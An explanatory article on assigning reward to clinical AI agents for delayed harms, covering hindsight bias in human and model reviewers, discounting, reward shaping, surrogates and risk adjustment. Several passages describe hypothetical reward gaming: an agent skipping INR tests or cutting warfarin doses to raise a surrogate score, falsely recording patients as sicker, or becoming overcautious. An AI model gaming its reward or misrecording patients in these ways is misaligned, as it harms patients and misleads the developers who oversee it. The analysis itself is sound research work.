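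The size of the effect seems to depend on what people are asked to rate. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, showed 212 people three fictional hospital incidents and an investigation's findings, and varied only what happened to the patient. Ratings of staff responsibility, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose from 2.99 after little or no harm to 3.25 after a death. Ratings of how important it was to investigate rose more, from 4.09 to 4.73, which suggests that people look harder for mistakes when the harm is worse. Nearly half the participants were members of the public. People with expertise in patient safety also showed the bias, but less strongly.

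Ratings of how avoidable the incident was barely changed with the outcome, at 4.02 after little or no harm and 3.98 after a death. But participants rated all the incidents as highly avoidable, so even if asking about avoidability gets around the bias, the answers may vary too little to provide much to train on.

### When a language model does the reviewing

A language model could read far more charts than doctors can, but it has biases of its own. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists one called fallacy oversight, in which a model acting as judge considers only whether the final result is correct and ignores faulty steps. A judge with this bias would approve an agent that skipped the check but happened to choose a safe antibiotic.

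Model judges can also be inconsistent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on general, non-clinical tasks. Even one of the stronger judges, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing swapped places. A majority vote among several judges didn't reliably help, because their errors were correlated. Adding more judges won't correct for hindsight if they all find a stroke obvious once they know it happened.

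Two studies from 2026 suggest why a stroke might look obvious. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) examined tests that use real hospital records to evaluate diagnostic agents. The people who wrote those records often already knew the diagnosis. The researchers gave four language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 patients, all emergency admissions at one US centre, and asked the models to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

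The models were right in 25.4% of cases when they read a reconstruction of what was known on arrival, 39.7% when they read a summary of the kind that benchmarks use, and 45.3% when they read the history in the discharge summary. Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version left the gaps about the same. The choice of symptoms also revealed the answer, as did words such as "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding in the gut). The gaps were similar in a second set of patients.

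Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Their reconstruction lacked the history a doctor would have taken at the bedside, so some of the extra information may have been available at the time. Still, a model that reviews an agent's decision from the discharge summary may have an easier case than the agent did.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) compared a model's choice of evidence before and after it had seen the whole case. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 had to request facts one at a time about each of 181 patients. After three requests, it diagnosed 33.1% of the cases correctly. The same model then saw each complete case, without the correct diagnosis, and picked the most useful facts. With three of those facts, it diagnosed 73.5% of the cases correctly.

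Part of the difference arose because some requests produced nothing new. But when Ling gave the model only as many hindsight facts as it had obtained by asking, it still got 63.0% right. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, the model made six requests without obtaining the fact it later ranked most useful.

The experiment measured how well a model finds evidence, not how harshly it judges others. But it suggests that a model reviewing a finished chart could identify the one question that would have revealed the stroke, even though it would probably not have asked that question itself. Ling also cites a 2026 study of clinical models by Matsuura and colleagues as evidence that later information can change judgements.

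Developers can reduce this problem for AI agents by saving the information available to the agent when it made its decision and showing the reviewer only that. Human reviewers can do something similar by reading each record in chronological order, starting with what was known at admission, as the two internists in the inpatient study did. But if the agent failed to ask about double vision, the saved file won't contain the answer, and the reviewer must again judge whether it should have asked.

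### How accurate would the verdicts have to be?

Because harm from a missed check is rare, a small error rate among reviewers can produce more false verdicts than true ones. In the illustrative figures used so far, a million encounters include 20,000 bad outcomes, of which 40 result from omitting the check. Suppose reviewers examine all 20,000 and recognise all 40, but also wrongly blame the omission in 1% of the other cases. They then add about 200 false verdicts, so five out of six penalties are mistaken.

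Reviewers would do better to examine only the patients who faced the hazard. At the same 2% rate, those patients have about 400 bad outcomes, and a 1% error rate adds only about four false verdicts to the 40 true ones. With a 10% error rate, there are 36 false verdicts, nearly as many as the true ones. A 10% error rate seems plausible, given how much knowing the outcome affects reviewers.

Narrowing the review this way requires a list of patients who faced the hazard. A drug database can supply one for warfarin and the antibiotic, but a developer with that list could test the agent on the interaction directly. For stroke, the hazard is the undiagnosed disease, so nobody can compile the list in advance.

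### Three explanations for one bleed

Even if everyone agrees that the antibiotic interacted with warfarin and caused the bleed, there are still three possible explanations for what the agent did.

The agent may never have considered the interaction. It may have considered it but misjudged the risk, for instance by assuming that a three-day course was too short to matter. Or it may have judged the risk correctly and accepted it because the infection was dangerous and the other antibiotics were unsuitable. An order for an extra INR test would suggest that the agent had considered the interaction. Without one, the record contains the same prescription and the same bleed in all three cases.

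| What the agent did | What it needs to learn |
|---|---|
| Never weighed the risk | To make the check |
| Weighed the risk wrongly | How large the risk is |
| Weighed the risk and reasonably accepted it | Nothing, since the patient was unlucky |

In each case, a low score makes the agent less likely to prescribe this antibiotic to someone on warfarin. Where a safe alternative exists, the reason arguably doesn't matter as long as fewer patients bleed. But some patients need this antibiotic, and the near-blocking alert for the same pair of drugs delayed treatment for some of them. Learning to avoid one pair also doesn't teach an agent to look for other interactions.

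Reasonable decisions that end badly are common in diagnosis. Newman-Toker and colleagues classed 3.98% of stroke admissions among people aged 18 to 44 as probable misses, compared with 0.59% among those aged 75 and over. They note that some misses in younger patients may follow from sound reasoning, because stroke is rare at that age. But they add that bedside tests can detect stroke at any age, so a doctor who relies on age alone may be giving it too much weight. A penalty can't show whether the doctor in a particular case reasoned soundly or relied too much on the patient's age.

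As an agent improves, a harm traced back to it becomes weaker evidence that it missed a check. Suppose 10,000 dizzy patients include 400 with a stroke, which is within the range that Seetge and Tarnutzer report. Suppose also that a full work-up misses one stroke in five, as early MRI does, and that an agent sends the patient home if it never considers a stroke.

| Agent fails to consider stroke in | Strokes missed through omission | Strokes missed despite the check | Share due to omission |
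|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of patients | 80 | 64 | 56% |
| 2% of patients | 8 | 78 | 9% |

About ten out of eleven of the better agent's missed strokes occur after it has done the check. Penalizing every missed stroke as carelessness would therefore mostly penalize careful work.

Developers can rerun an AI agent on the same case from the same inputs, which they can't do with a doctor, and add an instruction to consider a stroke. If the agent still sends the patient home in nearly every rerun, failing to consider a stroke probably didn't cause the harm. If it now orders a scan, the omission becomes a more plausible cause, but the result doesn't prove it. The agent may have considered a stroke the first time and dismissed it, and the reminder may just have made it more cautious.

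## What does a long delay between check and harm do to learning?

Even when reviewers correctly trace a harm to a missed check, they do so some time after the agent's decision. The delay is short for warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, since the Ontario study linked bleeds to antibiotics taken in the previous 14 days. Newman-Toker and colleagues used a 30-day window to search for missed strokes. A cancer that a doctor overlooks can grow for months or years before it causes symptoms.

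Reinforcement learning usually counts late rewards for less than early ones. The developer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives k steps later counts for γᵏ of its full value. A factor of 0.99 per day gives these weights:

| Time until the harm | Example | Weight left |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | A bleed at the end of the Ontario window | 87% |
| 30 days | A stroke at the end of the 30-day window | 74% |
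| 90 days | A death at a 90-day follow-up | 40% |
| 1 year | A missed cancer that causes symptoms | 2.6% |

Discounting does little damage in the warfarin and dizziness cases. It does severe damage in the cancer case, because the agent would treat 39 such harms a year from now as about as bad as one today.

The weights also depend on the length of a step. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, trained dosing policies with a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, which would reduce a penalty's weight by 97% over two weeks. They avoided much of this discounting by assigning the penalty for any death within 30 days of discharge to the last hour of the patient's stay, so the days after discharge did not reduce its weight.

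A developer can also set the discount factor to 1, which restores the full weight of a late harm, but credit assignment remains difficult. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that methods that pass value estimates back one step at a time can need exponentially more updates as the number of steps between action and reward grows. Methods that average whole outcomes avoid that problem but pick up noise from everything else that happens in between. In both cases, the number of steps matters more than the number of days. If an agent prescribes once and never sees the patient again, the bleed is one step away, however many days pass before it happens.

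### What happens during the wait

Health systems lose track of patients unless someone follows them up, as the research assistants in the Kenyan trial did by telephone. If 3% of patients left a health system each month, 69% would remain after a year and 48% after two.

How the reward handles patients with no later record matters even more. If the agent scores 1 whenever 30 days pass without a recorded bleed, it also scores 1 for a patient who bleeds and goes to a hospital outside the system. Excluding patients with no later record avoids this error but introduces bias, because patients who return for care are probably sicker than those who don't.

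Other clinicians also make decisions during the wait. A pharmacist may notice the interaction on day two and arrange an INR test, so an agent that skipped the check still scores 1. Or another doctor may add a painkiller that irritates the stomach, and the agent scores 0 for a bleed it did little to cause. These effects partly average out over many cases, unless they depend on where the agent works. An agent working with pharmacists who catch nearly everything would learn that it can safely skip the check.

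The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the outcome arrives. Suppose a model stays in use for six months and sees patients at a steady rate. With a 30-day window, the developer knows the outcomes of about five-sixths of its encounters before replacing it. With a 90-day window the share falls to half, and with a one-year window to zero. Late outcomes can still help train a successor, but they result from the old model's decisions. If the old model overlooked the warfarin interaction, the bleeds that followed won't teach its successor to check for kidney disease.

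### How long should an agent answer for a patient?

A shorter window reduces all these problems, and Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) argue for one in *MEDR*. Their method, medR, uses language models to write reward functions for intensive care. For comparison, they also trained policies on a plain outcome reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, counting deaths in intensive care rather than deaths within 90 days. They argue that an agent should be judged only on outcomes it can control. An agent penalised for a death 60 days after discharge might wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging patients is a bad idea, and become too cautious.

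That worry is reasonable, since an agent could easily avoid missed strokes by admitting nearly everyone who is dizzy. But a short scoring window leaves out harms that surface late. If scoring stopped at discharge, an agent that sent home a dizzy patient with a stroke would always get full marks. The agent controlled the decision that left the stroke untreated, even though the harm appears after the visit.

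Romero-Hernández and Camara provide some evidence for taking later outcomes into account. Using records of 47,144 intensive care stays, they trained one policy only to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge, with ten times as much weight on death. They then compared each policy's suggested doses with what clinicians had given to patients whose records were not used in training. Patients whose doses were closer to those suggested by either policy reported less pain. However, patients died slightly more often when their doses were closer to the pain-only policy's (a rank correlation of 0.119) and less often when they were closer to the joint policy's (−0.316). For patients with many chronic illnesses, the joint policy suggested less opioid and more propofol, a sedative, than the pain-only policy did.

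Romero-Hernández and Camara call these findings preliminary and observational. The pain-only policy suggested doses typical of patients with more illnesses, and those patients die more often anyway, so the doses may not have caused the deaths. The study compared counting deaths with ignoring them, not deaths in intensive care with later deaths, so it doesn't directly test the choice made by Xu and colleagues.

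Training on short-term outcomes can improve predictions of late harms. In *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit* (2024), models trained to predict short-term deaths often predicted later deaths better than models trained on those later deaths. One plausible reason is that a late death depends on much that nobody could see at the time of the prediction. However, predicting death is easier than choosing treatments that prevent it.

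The best window for counting harm probably depends on the hazard. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole raises the risk of bleeding on warfarin by a factor of about 2.7 to 5, according to the studies that Vega and colleagues review. Suppose the risk quadruples for 14 days, and that 10,000 patients taking both drugs would otherwise have had 10 bleeds in that time. They have 40 instead, and the interaction causes 30 of them (75%). Extending the window to 90 days adds about 54 unrelated bleeds and none from the interaction, so the interaction's share falls to 32%. For a missed cancer, a 14-day window would contain almost no harm. A developer can set a suitable window only for hazards it already knows about.

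### Paying part of the reward early

Instead of shortening the window, a developer can add rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and careless shaping can change what the agent learns to do. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell identified a form that avoids this. The developer defines a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state of the patient, and adds this reward whenever the patient moves from state s to state s′:

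F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy under the original reward is still the best after the addition. The paper also shows that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the developer knows more about the problem.

For the warfarin patient, let Φ be minus the estimated probability of a bleed, and set γ to 1. With an INR of 2.5, the risk might be 1%, so Φ is −0.01. If the INR climbs to 6 after the antibiotic and the risk reaches 10%, Φ falls to −0.10 and the agent receives −0.09 immediately, before any bleed occurs. If the INR then returns to normal without a bleed, the agent gets the 0.09 back. The best policy doesn't change because these additions cancel over the whole case.

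That cancellation limits what shaping can do. The guarantee normally requires every case to end at a potential of zero, so the shaping rewards always sum to minus the starting potential. GRPO, in the form described earlier, gives each attempt one total score. All eight attempts start from the same state, so shaping adds the same amount to each score, and subtracting the group average removes it. Shaping helps methods that learn from individual steps, but only as a head start. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that begins with the potential as its initial estimate of how good each state is.

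To shape the reward, a developer has to know roughly which states are dangerous before training starts. Shaping also can't directly reward a check that leaves no trace. Thinking about a drug interaction doesn't change the patient's INR, medicines or symptoms, so a potential based on the patient's state doesn't change either.

Xu and colleagues keep the form of the potential but drop the original reward. Their medR agent's reward is the change in a potential based on vital signs and laboratory results, minus a penalty for treatment, with no reward or penalty for survival or death. As they acknowledge, the guarantee depends on the original reward already defining good behaviour, so it doesn't carry over. They instead use survival and organ function to select among candidate reward functions. For sepsis, total reward under the selected function correlated at 0.68 with a score combining survival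 and organ function.

The medR paper reports much better results than with the plain outcome reward. In sepsis, the best version of medR had an estimated return of −12.4, compared with −45.3 for the outcome-trained policy. But the paper calculated both returns using a reward written by another language model, not patient deaths, so the comparison mostly shows that medR does well on a measure similar to its own reward.

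### Rewarding milestones in chronic disease

Milestone rewards are simpler but carry no such guarantee. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the company Altitude, applies them to chronic diseases such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The agent receives one reward when a patient first improves by a meaningful amount, such as a 15 mmHg fall in systolic blood pressure, another at an intermediate stage, and a third when the disease is under control.

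In the proposal, the authors calculate that following 1,000 patients for a year would yield about 10 reward events if the reward were based only on mortality, 200 if it were a single reward for reaching control, and 700 to 1,500 if it were based on the three milestones together. The control and milestone figures rest on their assumption that about half of patients reach the first milestone within a year and a fifth reach control.

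In Singh and colleagues' own simulation, however, rewarding the agent only at the end worked better than milestone rewards. Among simulated patients with type 2 diabetes, the agent rewarded only at the end brought the disease under control in 42%. With milestone rewards the figure was 17%, below the 27% achieved by the simulated clinicians whose decisions supplied the training data. For high blood pressure, the figures were 18% with the end reward, 12% with milestones and 14% for the clinicians. Singh and colleagues suggest that the agent received enough reward for partial improvement that it stopped pursuing full control. They expect milestones to do better in richer simulations, but have not shown this.

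*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) also suggests that frequent rewards are not enough. It compares a reward learned from clinical notes with one based on NEWS2, a warning score calculated from vital signs. Both give frequent feedback, but the policy trained with the notes-based reward had consistently stronger associations with outcomes that matter to patients.

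### Sharing out the final score

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, starts from the final result and works backwards. A neural network reads completed cases and learns to predict, at every step, how the case will end. Each step then receives the change in the prediction as its reward. An invented version of the warfarin case shows the arithmetic:

| Step | Predicted chance of no bleed | Reward |
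|---|---|---|
| Patient on warfarin reports an infection | 98% | |
| Agent prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | 94% | −0.04 |
| A week passes without an INR test | 90% | −0.04 |
| Patient bleeds | 0% | −0.90 |

If the patient doesn't bleed, the last reward is +0.10, but the prescription still receives −0.04. This is an advantage over scoring the whole case, because a patient who escapes harm by luck no longer makes the prescription look harmless. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also prove that redistributing the reward this way does not change the best policy.

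The method learned faster than a standard method on 32 of 52 Atari games and slower on the other 20, and it reached higher final scores on 29. The gains were largest in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where the method moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. The agents played 200 million frames of each game, which is more experience than any hospital can provide.

The network needs enough completed cases to learn that the prescription was dangerous, so training still has to wait for the bleeds to occur. The researchers warn that the network performs poorly on very long sequences and that prediction errors can create false rewards. Even a perfect network would penalize the agent by the same 0.04 whether or not the agent had considered the interaction, unless the case record showed a difference.

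Later methods share out the score in other ways. One, listed in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), gives every step an equal share, so the prescription and the question about allergies would get the same blame for the bleed. Xu and colleagues had a language model read each case, including whether the patient survived, and choose the decisive steps. In dialysis dosing, the resulting policy matched clinicians' treatment of survivors 51% of the time, compared with 66% for medR, although both figures varied widely between runs. They attribute the lower match to hindsight bias.

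### A clotting test in place of a bleed

A surrogate outcome is an earlier measurement used in place of a later harm. For the warfarin patient, the obvious choice is an INR test a few days after the antibiotic. The agent could receive a score of 1 if the result is between 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise. The score arrives within a week, and many more patients have an INR out of range than bleed.

But the INR can improve without any fall in bleeding. Suppose that, out of 10,000 patients on warfarin, 3,000 have an INR out of range. If 0.8% of those patients bleed and 0.2% of the others do, there are 38 bleeds. Training on the INR then reduces the number out of range to 2,000, which should leave 32 bleeds. The agent also starts giving 1,000 of the patients an anti-inflammatory painkiller, which can cause stomach bleeding with little effect on the INR. If that adds six bleeds, the total is back to 38,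 even though the surrogate has improved by a third.

The agent could also raise its score without improving anyone's INR. If patients without a test don't count against it, it can avoid bad results by ordering fewer tests. If the developer penalises only high values, the agent can cut the warfarin dose too far, which lowers the INR and raises the patient's risk of clots.

A surrogate that combines several measurements is less likely to mislead. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) use historical data to predict a long-term outcome from several short-term ones, then use the prediction in place of the outcome. In a test on a California job-training programme, they could estimate the effect on average employment over nine years from employment in the first six quarters, with standard errors 35% smaller than when using the nine-year outcome directly.

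The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that knowing the treatment doesn't help predict the long-term outcome once the short-term measurements are known. In the warfarin case, two patients with the same INR and the same characteristics must have the same risk of bleeding, whichever policy guided their treatment. The painkiller violates this assumption. Adding painkiller use to the index would fix the problem, but the developer would already have to know about the hazard.

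*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) makes two further assumptions. The choice of policy must not depend on unmeasured differences between patients, which a randomised trial can ensure. The relationship between the measurements and the outcome must also be the same in the historical data as in the new patients. Training makes the second assumption less likely to hold, because the agent searches for whatever raises the index, including actions that were rare in the historical patients' care.

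A hidden cause can also bias the index. Frail patients may have both an unstable INR and a higher risk of bleeding for other reasons, so the historical data would overstate how many bleeds a better INR prevents. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding leads to overestimates of long-term effects. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, the short-term measure improves while the long-term outcome gets worse.

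Businesses have tested surrogates more thoroughly because they can wait and compare. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 200 experiments at Netflix. Conclusions based on 14 days of data agreed with the measured results at day 63 about 95% of the time. However, the 14-day index identified only about two-thirds to four-fifths of the changes that had a clear benefit at day 63. Netflix's task was also easier than predicting a bleed from an INR, because Netflix used early readings of the same quantity it wanted to predict. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, calls such a measure an autosurrogate.

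*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) is closer to training an agent because it used short-term data to learn a policy. A policy trained directly on revenue in the first six months did not detectably outperform the status quo, but a policy trained on an index that predicted 18-month revenue did better. By analogy, a developer should reward a low predicted risk of bleeding, based on the INR, age, kidney function and other medicines, rather than just an INR within range.

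When an agent sends home a dizzy patient with an undiagnosed stroke, no routine measurement like the INR tracks the danger over the following days. A phone call the next morning might reveal new symptoms, but a patient who is still only dizzy would sound much like one with a harmless inner-ear disorder.

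## How does a patient's own risk distort the signal?

Even a harm that appears within days depends on the patient as well as the agent. Sicker patients get more checks and also suffer more harm. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia at an American medical centre and its affiliates. Severely ill patients had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy ones.

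Suppose 1,000 high-risk and 1,000 low-risk patients are about to start a medicine. A check before they start cuts the risk of harm by 40% in both groups, from 10% to 6% in high-risk patients and from 1% to 0.6% in low-risk patients. Clinicians do the check for 80% of the high-risk patients and 20% of the low-risk ones.

| Group | Patients | Harm rate | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, checked | 800 | 6% | 48 |
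| High risk, unchecked | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Low risk, checked | 200 | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| Low risk, unchecked | 800 | 1% | 8 |

Of the 1,000 checked patients, 4.9% come to harm, compared with 2.8% of the 1,000 unchecked patients. A developer who rewarded each option by its average result would give 0.951 to checking and 0.972 to not checking, so training would discourage a check that helps everyone. Applying each harm rate to the whole population removes the distortion. If clinicians checked all 2,000 patients, 3.3% would come to harm, compared with 5.5% if they checked none.

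Training can repeat this mistake when it compares outcomes across different patients. Comparing eight attempts in a simulator avoids it because all eight concern the same patient. An agent that learns from clinicians' records can still make it, and so can a developer who ranks two agents by their patients' outcomes when one works in a heart clinic and the other in a student health centre.

### Scoring against expected harm

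Risk adjustment compares the harm observed with the harm expected for patients of that severity. Hospitals have long faced such comparisons. The standardised mortality ratio, for example, compares a hospital's observed death rate with a rate calculated from patients with similar risk factors elsewhere (*Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*).

In the example, 6.8% of all high-risk patients and 0.92% of all low-risk patients come to harm. At those rates, the checked patients had 49.2 harms against an expected 56.2, and the unchecked patients had 28 against an expected 21.0. Adjusting for risk therefore reverses the result, and checking now scores better than not checking. For a single patient, the reward would be the expected harm minus the actual harm. The agent would receive 0.068 when a high-risk patient stays well and −0.932 when one comes to harm.

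The adjusted scores still understate the check's benefit. They differ by about 14 harms per 1,000 patients, but the check prevents 22. Most of the high-risk patients had received the check, so the expected harm rate of 6.8% already includes much of its benefit. A developer could calculate expected harm from unchecked patients alone, but can't identify those patients when checks aren't recorded.

### Matching and weighting

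Matching compares each checked patient with an unchecked patient of the same recorded risk. Weighting keeps every patient but counts each one as 1 divided by the probability of the decision made for that patient. A checked high-risk patient counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 patients, and a checked low-risk patient as 1/0.2, or 5. Weighted harms among checked patients are 48 × 1.25 + 1.2 × 5 = 66 out of 2,000, or 3.3%. The same calculation for unchecked patients gives 5.5%, and both figures are correct.

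Weighting works only if clinicians sometimes do the check and sometimes miss it for every kind of patient. If they checked 999 of 1,000 high-risk patients, the one they missed would have to stand in for all 1,000. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports an extreme case from a Korean stroke registry. Rhee trained policies to choose among six combinations of medicines after a stroke, then tried to evaluate one by weighting patients according to how well their actual treatment matched its choices. A few patients received such large weights that 44,894 records carried about as much information as 94.

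### Risk that the doctor sees and the record omits

Both repairs assume that the record contains every risk factor that influenced the decision to check. A doctor may check because the patient looks grey, or because the patient's daughter mentions bruises. If nobody writes this down, the adjustment can't account for the extra risk it suggests.

Suppose clinicians in the worked example know each patient's true risk group, but the record sometimes gets it wrong, at random. A developer who adjusts for the recorded group would obtain these estimates:

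| Recorded risk group is right for | Estimated harm with check | Estimated harm without check |
|---|---|---|
| No group recorded | 4.9% | 2.8% |
| 80% of patients | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| 90% of patients | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 95% of patients | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| All patients | 3.3% | 5.5% |

The check still looks harmful after adjustment when the record is right for 80% of patients. When the record is right for 90%, the check looks beneficial, but the estimate shows less than a tenth of the true benefit. Adding more patients doesn't help, because it only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

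Real records seem to leave out much of what doctors know. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied laboratory tests for 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of 174 tests, the time of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did. A plausible reason is that an order, especially at an odd hour, reflects a doctor's concern. They point out that researchers can use such patterns by modelling them explicitly. A developer could therefore treat the timing of orders as a sign of concern, but a check that leaves no trace in the record produces no order. When a check does lead to an order, adjusting for the order may remove part of the check's own effect.

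Sometimes patients are treated differently entirely because of a doctor's judgement. *Timing of pharmacologic venous thromboembolism prophylaxis initiation for trauma patients*, a review, compared early and late use of clot-preventing drugs after abdominal injuries. Patients who got the drugs late had worse injuries, possibly because surgeons feared they would bleed. The reviewers considered this bias impossible to remove from observational data because the surgeons deliberately chose whom to treat late.

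Rhee's data contain a similar case. Doctors give anticoagulants to stroke patients with an irregular heartbeat to prevent further strokes. Even after weighting, the recurrence rate was one percentage point higher in treated patients than in untreated ones. Rhee warns against concluding that the drugs cause strokes. The treated patients' initial strokes had been more severe, and the untreated group of 527 was too small for a reliable comparison.

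A developer who suspects hidden risk can estimate how much it might distort the signal. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a form of sensitivity analysis in which the analyst sets a limit on how strongly unrecorded factors could influence treatment and outcome. The analysis then gives a range of possible values for a policy instead of a single value. If the range includes both benefit and harm, the developer needs better data before using the estimate as a reward. The analyst has to set the limit by judgement, because they can't measure from the data how much the record leaves out.

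### Treatment policies learned from records

Perera and colleagues ask whether policies that seem to outperform clinicians in old records have found better decisions or just imitated flawed ones in a complicated way. Two studies from August 2026 give reason for concern.

Rhee initially scored treatment by the patient's disability after three months, with an extra penalty for early worsening. On this score, the learned policy beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The gain was small, since one point on the seven-level disability scale changed the score by 0.167, but it looked reliable. By Rhee's approximate calculation, a hidden factor would have needed about an 18-fold association with both treatment and outcome to account for the gain.

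Rhee then predicted each patient's disability and early worsening from their initial condition, and subtracted the predictions from the reward. The policy's advantage fell to 0.0025, with a confidence interval from −0.002 to +0.007. When Rhee used disability at one year instead, the advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

Rhee interprets this as a sign that severity leaks into the reward because sicker patients get more intensive treatment and have worse outcomes, a pattern the evaluation wrongly counts as an effect of treatment. But subtracting a prediction based only on the patient's starting condition takes the same amount from both policies, so it should not change the true difference between them. The drop is better evidence that the original estimate was unreliable than that severity explains all of it. Rhee, the sole author and an employee of a medical AI company, calls the subtraction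 a stress test and accepts that it may remove some real benefit.

Doctors in intensive care reduce the drugs that support blood pressure when a patient recovers. They also stop these drugs when a dying patient moves to comfort care. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, examined a dangerous gap in the records used for training, which did not label this change of goal.

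Ren and Liao trained a model to predict clinicians' doses for sepsis, then raised the values of lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, in its test cases. Guidelines recommend using lactate to guide more intensive treatment, but at moderate to high levels the model recommended about 15% less treatment than at the lowest level. A second model, which was not given earlier doses and had several other safeguards, recommended about 10% more. Yet the first model had scored better on both standard measures, one of which was based only on agreement with the clinicians.

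The researchers attribute the failure to comfort care. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it directly without labels, and the two models differed in too many ways to isolate the cause. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) also raises the concern about comfort care, and adds that patients at the hospital where an agent is used may differ from those in its training records. Correcting for confounding at one hospital may therefore not be enough at another.

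### When adjustment adds bias

Risk adjustment can also introduce an error that the crude figures did not have. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) shows this with two imaginary hospitals. Each treats 7,000 patients with the same illnesses, gives the same care and has 1,500 deaths. Hospital A records its patients' other illnesses correctly, but hospital B leaves many out.

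Hospitals A and B each had 1,500 deaths, and comparing those crude counts was fair, but risk adjustment made the comparison misleading. The model predicts 1,500 deaths at hospital A, so its mortality ratio is 100. Hospital B's patients appear healthier in the records, so the model predicts only 743 deaths there. Its ratio of 202 wrongly suggests that its patients died at about twice the rate they should have.

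Epidemiologists call the underlying mistake the constant risk fallacy, the assumption that a risk factor carries the same risk everywhere. It can arise even with accurate records. If a hospital admits many people with minor problems as emergencies, its emergency patients are in less danger than those elsewhere. The model still predicts many deaths among them, so the hospital's ratio of actual to predicted deaths is misleadingly low.

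Mohammed and colleagues looked for signs of the fallacy in four English hospitals. The hospital with the lowest ratio recorded the most illnesses per patient, although other measures did not suggest that its patients were sicker. In the second year, it discharged 20.4% of its emergency admissions on the same day, compared with 11.0% at the hospital with the highest ratio. Age, sex and neighbourhood deprivation were safe to adjust for. The researchers suggest asking whether a variable's recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital.

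In *Monitoring mortality* (2009), Aylin, Bottle and Jarman defended the ratio, which their unit at Imperial College London had developed. They agreed that poor coding affects the ratio but objected that the two-hospital example was extreme and artificial, and that the size of the effect matters. The objection is fair, since the example proves only that the error is possible. A high ratio could also accompany bad care. Mid Staffordshire, one of the four hospitals, had a ratio of 127, and a regulator later called the trust "appalling". Yet Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* reports that, at about the same time, a guide based on mortality data listed Mid Staffordshire among England's most improved hospitals.

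A clinical agent can distort the ratio more than a hospital can, because it may write the record from which the developer calculates expected harm. In the worked example, labelling 100 low-risk patients as high-risk adds 5.9 to the expected harms, while the real benefit of checking was worth only 7 on the same score. An agent could therefore learn to describe its patients as sicker than they are. Developers can limit this by calculating expected harm only from information that others recorded before the agent saw the patient.

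They can also plot observed and expected deaths separately, as Mohammed and Stevens (2013) did in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* after one English trust's ratio had risen from 99 to 118. Separate plots show whether a ratio rose because more patients died or because the model predicted fewer deaths.

### Comparing teams instead of patients

An instrumental variable changes how often clinicians make a check but has no other connection with the patient's outcome. The staff rota is a candidate because patients don't choose who is on duty. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the rota to study tests for heart attack in emergency care, where some triage teams tested more patients than others. More testing greatly reduced adverse events, but only among high-risk patients.

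In the worked example, suppose one team checks 70% of its patients and another checks 30%. Both teams have the same mix of patients, and each team checks both risk groups at the same rate. Harm is then 3.96% for the first team and 4.84% for the second. Dividing the 0.88-point difference in harm by the 40-point difference in checking gives the correct benefit of 2.2 percentage points, without anyone having to know a patient's risk.

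The calculation fails if the teams differ in other ways. Suppose the team that checks more also notices infections sooner, which prevents another 0.4 points of harm. The estimated benefit of the check rises to 3.2 points, because dividing by 40% magnifies the 0.4 points that have nothing to do with the check.

Rhee tried an instrument of this kind, using how often each hospital prescribed anticoagulants. It predicted treatment well, but 10 of 28 patient characteristics also varied with the hospital's prescribing rate, so Rhee rejected the result. The method also requires a record of the checks. Without one, a developer can see that one team's patients do better, but can't divide that difference by the difference in checking to estimate the effect of a check.

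### Randomising the prompt

A developer can create a clean instrument by randomizing whether the agent receives a reminder, such as "consider interactions with warfarin". With enough patients, the groups with and without the reminder will be alike in every risk, including those only the doctor can see. Withholding a necessary check would be unethical, but patients in the group without the reminder still receive the usual care, provided the reminder isn't already part of it.

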